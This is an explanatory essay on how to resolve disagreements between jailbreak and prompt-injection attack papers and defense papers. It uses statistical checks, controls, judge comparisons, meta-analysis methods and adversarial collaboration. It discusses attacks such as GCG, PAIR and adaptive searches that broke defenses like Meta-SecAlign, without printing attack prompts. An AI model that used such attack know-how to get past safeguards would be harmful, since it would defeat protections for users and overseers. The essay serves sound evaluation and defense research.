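When an attack paper and a defense paper disagree, seven checks can help a reader find out why. Some come directly from published advice. Others adapt methods from medicine and psychology to attack success rates (ASRs), and nobody knows how often the adapted checks give false alarms in AI safety research.

| Check | Data needed | Origin |
|---|---|---|
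| 1. Match cells and test the gap | Full test settings and counts of successes | Published methods |
| 2. Test orderings across papers | Rates for weaker and stronger attackers | Adapted from checks within one paper |
| 3. Exchange attacks, defenses and judges | Working code and stored responses | Adapted from published retests |
| 4. Run controls | New runs with plain requests and a dummy defense | Plain requests published, dummy defense adapted |
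| 5. Close the loop | Separate comparisons among three defenses | Adapted from medicine |
| 6. Look for excess success | Several studies and each one's chance of success | Adapted from medicine and psychology |
| 7. Ask whether the later paper always wins | Dated pairs of papers, including failed attacks | Informal |

### 1. Match cells and test the gap

The reader starts by listing the attack, defense, model, requests, judge and number of allowed attempts used to produce each rate. If any of these differ, both rates may be right. In their review, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across papers when the protocols differed enough to change the quantity being estimated.

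Two papers could both describe their test as "GCG on Llama 3.1 8B" and report attack success rates (ASRs) 38 percentage points apart because their setups differed. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran this attack with several reasonable setups. ASR ranged from 71% to 85% when the model received a system message, which contains standing instructions, and fell to 47% without one.

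If the cells do match, the next step is to see whether chance could explain the gap. For an observed rate p from n requests, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Successes in 100 requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 50 | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 95 | 88.8% to 97.8% |

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width at 0% and 100%, the rates many attack and defense papers report. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this wrongly suggests certainty and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on simulated and real data and also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

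According to Beyer and colleagues, most jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If two papers each test 100 requests and the true attack success rate is 50% in both, their measured rates could still differ by 14 points by chance. If both papers used the same requests and published the outcome for each, readers could run a more sensitive test on the requests where the outcomes differ. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

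Small samples can still establish large differences, as the AgentDojo results for Meta-SecAlign show. In the developers' test, a template attack succeeded on 1.9% of 949 pairs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.0%. In the retest, the same template succeeded on about 3 of 80 pairs, with an overlapping interval of 1.3% to 10.5%. The automated search succeeded on about 77 of 80, with an interval of 89% to 99%, far above both.

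The intervals account only for chance in which requests the researchers tested. They will be too narrow if many requests are near-duplicates, or if someone treats 50 responses to each of 100 requests as 5,000 independent results. Testing more requests makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't reveal or correct bias in the judge.

### 2. Test orderings across papers

Giving an attacker more attempts, access or knowledge should never lower the best achievable success rate. This ordering rule exposed contradictions within single papers on image classifiers, and it also works across papers if they use the same model, defense, requests and judge.

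Suppose one paper reports a 20% ASR for an attacker who can inspect the model's internals, and another reports 60% for an attacker who can only send messages, with the same number of attempts. If the gap is too large to be chance, the stronger attacker must also be able to reach about 60%, so the first paper's test was weak and its 20% understates the danger. This check is unusually informative because most conflicts do not reveal which number is misleading, and it requires no new experiments.

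This check works only when one attacker can do everything the other can. An attacker with ten attempts and access to the model's internals is not clearly stronger or weaker than one with 800 attempts and no access. Differences in the test can also create false alarms. Meta-SecAlign reports a 47.1% attack success rate for an attack that used the model's internals, while the later search reached 96% without them. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so the gap is only a reason to suspect that the first attack was weak. Running both attacks on the same tasks would settle the matter.

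### 3. Exchange attacks, defenses and judges

An exchange takes more work but reveals more. Researchers run the attack paper's attack on the defense paper's defense, and the defense paper's attack on the attack paper's target. Both papers' judges then score all the responses.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The attack beats the defense under both judges | The defense paper's test was too weak |
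| The attack fails under both judges | The published attack does not extend to this defense |
| The attack succeeds under only one judge | The judges count different things as success |
| The defense paper's attack fails even without the defense | The low ASR is not evidence for the defense |

The 2025 retest of twelve defenses was a partial exchange, because it included the fixed template that some of the defenses' developers had used.

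Adding the second judge is easy if researchers have stored the responses. Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to about 5.3 million responses and found that the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They suggest that developers of any new attack or defense read about 100 responses themselves to check that the judge still works.

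The choice of attack matters because a defense may resist a whole family of similar attacks but fail against a different kind. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also held up relatively well against other attacks that try to make the model produce the same opening words. It remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those words. Comparing two papers that both used attacks from the GCG family would not have revealed this weakness.

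A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. The attack may need adjusting to the new defense, or someone may have reimplemented it incorrectly, a problem that also arose in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Sending the results to the original team for comment, as Tramèr and colleagues did, helps catch implementation errors.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a stronger version, in which the attacker knows the defense's rules and adapts the attack to them. Its protocol also records how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks the user to approve an action. A defense that requires approval for every action could have a low ASR because it passes the decision, and the risk of a mistake, to the user.

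### 4. Run controls

A control is a case where researchers know roughly what an experiment should find, or what it would find without the thing they are testing. For an attack, the natural control is to resend the original request unchanged, as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a stronger control that makes a small random change to the request each time.

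Readers need a model's starting rate of harmful answers as well as the gap between an attack and its control, because the gap alone does not measure overall safety. If a model already gives harmful answers to 80% of plain requests, an attack can raise that rate by at most 20 points, while an attack on a model that starts at 5% could raise it by 95. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which reports such gaps, therefore treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

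A dummy defense that returns the same refusal to every request is a useful control. Its true ASR is zero, so any measured successes must come from judge error or a fault in the test. If the dummy also matches or beats every real defense, the benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal, and researchers need to add harmless requests, which the dummy will always fail. Beyer and colleagues note that testing over-refusal takes relatively little compute, since each harmless request needs only one response. One public collection, CoCoNot, includes 1,306 suitable examples.

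A judge can pass the dummy test and still be unreliable, because a standard refusal is easy to recognize and real defenses can produce stranger text. Beyer and colleagues cite a study by Hughes and others in which a judge wrongly counted more failed attacks as successes on models defended with Circuit Breakers than on ordinary models. The control for attacks can also mislead if researchers set the model's randomness so high that its answers become incoherent.

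### 5. Close the loop

Network meta-analysis is a way of combining trials of several treatments, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. If one trial compares drug A with a placebo, C, and another compares drug B with C, subtracting the second result from the first gives an indirect comparison of A and B. *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* traces the simplest version to a 1997 paper by Bucher and colleagues. When a further trial compares A and B directly, the three trials form a loop, and researchers can check that

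A − B is close to (A − C) − (B − C).

The same check could work for two defenses, A and B, with C as the unprotected model. Log-odds are a better scale than percentages, because a defense can't remove more than 10 points from an attack that succeeds only 10% of the time. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and a comparison between two rates is the difference between their log-odds. If the two tests had s₁ and s₂ successes and f₁ and f₂ failures, the difference has a standard error of

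√(1/s₁ + 1/f₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/f₂).

The standard error for the whole loop is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the three comparisons. If the direct and indirect results differ by more than 1.96 times this standard error, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The rates below, from *JailbreakRadar*, show how the calculation works and how it can mislead. Suppose three separate papers had obtained these rates, with 100 requests for each rate.

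| Comparison | Attack | Rates | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard − no defense | PAIR | 56% and 64% | −0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 − no defense | GCG | 17% and 57% | −1.87 |
| PromptGuard − Llama Guard 3, indirect | | | 1.53 |
| PromptGuard − Llama Guard 3, direct | GCG | 12% and 17% | −0.41 |

PromptGuard looks much worse than Llama Guard 3 in the indirect comparison but slightly better in the direct one. The gap between the two results is 1.94, with a standard error of 0.60, so chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 800 times. Yet the rates all come from one study with one protocol, and they could all be exactly right. The two comparisons disagree because PromptGuard stops most GCG attacks but few PAIR attacks, and the papers in this example used different attacks.

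Statisticians would call this an interaction between attack and defense. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug works better for some patients than others. *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?* explains that inconsistency arises when the features that change a treatment's effect, such as disease severity, are unevenly spread across the comparisons. The choice of attack probably changes a defense's effect more than most differences between patients change a drug's, so loops of ASRs will often be inconsistent even when nobody has made a mistake.

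A broken loop is better evidence of error if all three papers used the same attack, model, requests and attempt budget. The most likely causes are then the judge, the code or selective reporting. According to *Identifying inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, sponsorship bias can break a loop if it acts differently in different comparisons. For example, if company A reported that its defense beat B's, B reported that its defense beat C's, and C reported that its defense beat A's, no set of true effects could produce all three results.

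The condition that the comparisons share must also be the same each time, as *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* notes for drugs. "No defense" on Vicuna-7B is a very different starting point from "no defense" on GPT-5.1. The comparisons must also come from separate experiments, because the differences between three rates in a single table always agree with each other by arithmetic.

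Even in medicine, the check often misses real problems. In *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) tested 201 published networks and found evidence of inconsistency in 14% of them at the usual 5% threshold. They estimate that 12% to 20% were truly inconsistent, assuming the test detects 50% to 80% of such cases.

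The check is weakest when attack success rates against AI safeguards are near zero, although these near-perfect results most need checking. The log-odds of 0% are infinite, so statisticians usually add half a success and half a failure to each count. Comparing 0 successes in 100 with 50 in 100 then gives a log odds ratio with a standard error of 1.43. Even if the other two comparisons were exact, the direct and indirect results would have to differ at least 16-fold in odds before readers could rule out chance.

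### 6. Look for excess success

Some sets of results are suspicious because they contain too few failures. If ten studies each have a 60% chance of success, about six should succeed. All ten will do so only

0.6^10 = 0.6%

of the time. A reader who sees ten successes can reasonably suspect that some failures are missing, or that the researchers adjusted their analyses until they worked.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos turned this reasoning into a test in 2007, in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. The test compares the number of statistically significant studies with the number expected from each study's power, its chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. They found a clear or possible excess of significant studies in six of eight large sets of clinical trials, and across ten sets of trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia. They called the test exploratory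 and warned that its result may depend on earlier assumptions.

Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014), in *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, applied a version of this check to single articles. They estimated each experiment's chance of success from its reported effect and sample size, multiplied these chances, and flagged articles where the product was below 10%. In one illustration, five experiments with chances between 32% and 52% would all succeed only 1.8% of the time. Of the 18 articles with enough experiments and detail to test, 15 fell below the threshold.

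A flagged article's claim may still be true. Francis and colleagues say that a flag means the evidence is weaker than it looks, and that the test cannot identify which experiment is at fault. The original researchers might have left out failed experiments, or each published experiment might have its own flaw.

Critics object to the reasoning behind the test and to how researchers have used it. *It Does Not Follow*, published in 2012, accuses Francis of faulty logic and of cherry-picking papers to criticize. The 2014 study addresses the charge of cherry-picking by testing every eligible psychology or education article in *Science* from 2005 to 2012.

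Another criticism is that a flag often does not help answer the question readers care about, whether the effect is real. *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test* (Simonsohn, 2014) calls the test's conclusions "pointless", using the example of a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same experiments. One well-known effect was significant in 31 of them. If the other five had not reported their results, the test would have flagged 31 significant results out of 31 as too good to be true (a probability of about 1%), even though the effect was real.

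Morey (2015), in *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis*, disputed the expected number of failures. In a simulation, each researcher kept running experiments with a 50% chance of success, stopped at the first failure and published everything. The test predicts an average of 2.5 failures in a set of five experiments, but every simulated set of five had exactly one. Francis replied that a set of five is only part of the evidence, and that half of all the simulated experiments failed, as expected. Both are right about the arithmetic, but they disagree about which experiments a reader should count, and readers can rarely settle that from a published paper.

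Real differences between studies also complicate the test, because a study of a stronger effect is more likely to find a significant result. A 2021 correction by Stanley and colleagues allows for this, but *Power Failure* (2026) argues that it makes the test too cautious. In simulations where 80% of the nonsignificant results were missing, the corrected test detected the bias 30% of the time, compared with 88% and 98% for two older tests. All three often missed the bias when half of the nonsignificant results were missing.

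For attack papers, the test is more useful for small improvements than for large ones. An attack that raises ASR from 0% to 95% will produce a significant result almost every time, so consistent success is expected. But suppose a paper reports that its attack beat a rival by a statistically significant margin on five benchmarks with 100 requests each. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, each comparison has only about a 30% chance of being significant, and all five will be significant about 0.2% of the time. A reader should then wonder how many other benchmarks the researchers tried.

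The test can't show how many attack ideas failed before one worked. Those failures never become studies, and no published power calculation includes them.

### 7. Ask whether the later paper always wins

One check is to collect pairs of attack and defense papers that disagree and note which came later. If the results nearly always favor the later paper, publication order predicts them better than any property of the defense does. Readers should then expect the newest defense to fail when someone tests it again, whatever results its developers report.

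Meta-SecAlign's history fits this pattern so far. A later attack broke it, and a still later defense, SecPO, stopped most attacks of the same type. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of robustness research, concludes more generally that systems are consistently less robust than originally reported when researchers use stronger attacks and stricter tests.

Some defenses do hold up under later attacks. Madry and colleagues' image classifier kept most of its reported accuracy, which is better evidence of robustness than a high score in the paper that introduced it. Such evidence exists only when capable attackers have tried to break a defense and published their failures.

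That requirement is also the check's main weakness. Because failed attacks often go unpublished, every later paper could report a successful attack even if most defenses held. The attackers also have a fair advantage because they have read the earlier paper. An unbroken record of successful attacks therefore does not show whether the original tests were careless, the attackers had a new idea, or the failures went unpublished.

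Announcing a retest in advance avoids missing failures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* specifies what each outcome would mean for a newer type of defense. An ASR that stays near zero under a strong adaptive attack would be evidence of real progress over earlier defenses. If the defense breaks as the earlier ones did, the reported numbers "are not measuring security".

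### A worked example

The following example is invented. A defense paper and an attack paper test the same defended model on the same kinds of requests. Each attempt truly succeeds 5% of the time, every request is equally easy, and attempts do not affect one another. The defense paper makes one attempt per request and the attack paper makes fifty. With a perfect judge, the expected rates are

5% and 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%.

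The papers appear to contradict each other, but they describe the same model. The whole gap comes from the attempt budget.

Now suppose both papers use a judge that recognizes 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures. It will pass a single response with probability

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064.

The defense paper should therefore report about 6.4%, and the attack paper about 1 − 0.936^50 = 96.3%.

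The usual correction for judge error recovers the truth for the defense paper, since (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 5%. Applied directly to the attack paper, it gives (0.963 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 107%, which is impossible. The judge's error rates are for single responses, and the 96.3% is the chance that at least one response in fifty passes. A reader has to undo the attempts before correcting for the judge:

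1 − (1 − 0.963)^(1/50) = 0.064

(0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.05

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%.

A control is still important here, because if an attack that never worked were tried fifty times on each request, this judge would wrongly count at least one success on 64% of requests.

Sampling error affects the two papers differently. If the defense paper counted 6 successes in 100 requests, the Wilson interval runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. After correction for the judge, that range is compatible with anything from 36% to nearly 100% success in fifty attempts, so the defense paper's result is consistent with the attack paper's but would have predicted it poorly. Inferring the success rate per attempt from the attack paper's result is more precise. If the attack paper counted 96 successes in 100 requests, the implied rate is between about 3% and 7%.

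This reasoning assumes that all requests are equally easy. If 5 requests in 100 always worked and the other 95 never did, the true success rate would be 5% with either one attempt or fifty, and the attack paper's 92% would be a real contradiction. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the papers publish the verdict on each response. With those verdicts, readers also wouldn't need the assumption.

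### Adversarial collaboration

Researchers with conflicting views can also run an adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each side. For AI safeguards, an attack team and a defense team could agree on the requests, the judge, the attempt budget, what the attacker may know, and the ASR above which the defense has failed. A neutral team could then run the attacks on a fixed version of the defense. Neither side would have good grounds to complain later that the budget was unrealistic or the judge too lenient.

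A completed example comes from research on consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and places it mainly toward the back of the brain. Supporters of each theory had gathered evidence separately for years, and their results tended to depend on the methods they chose.

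*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers. They agreed on three predictions and the criteria for passing and failing, and registered them before the study. The neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds. They used three recording methods so that neither side could easily blame a failure on the limits of one. They developed their analysis methods on a third of the data and tested them on the rest, to avoid choosing an analysis that suited the results.

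Each theory had some successes, but each also made a prediction that the results did not support. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, but none of the 655 electrodes there showed the expected pattern of responses to an image's appearance and disappearance. Poor equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the recordings did show strong responses there when images appeared. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchronized activity between areas at the back of the brain, and the researchers did not find it. That failure is less conclusive, because only 12 electrodes were in one of the key areas.

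The study did not settle which theory is right, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict. The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, because their mathematical or computational cores are hard to test. Supporters can therefore revise those predictions and keep the rest of their theory. The teams also had not agreed on a formula for combining results across predictions and recording methods. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

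This outcome seems to be typical. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were better. The projects rarely produced a clear winner, and researchers rarely gave up their original theory, though many ended up understanding the problem in more detail. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody from an abandoned project responded.

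Compromise can also weaken the test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on another such project, warns that searching for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test side issues. Attack and defense teams could make the same mistake by agreeing on a limit of ten attempts because both have the resources for it, when real attackers would make thousands. They do have one advantage over the consciousness researchers because a defense is a particular piece of software. If its developers change it after a failed test, the original version has still failed, and the new one needs its own test.
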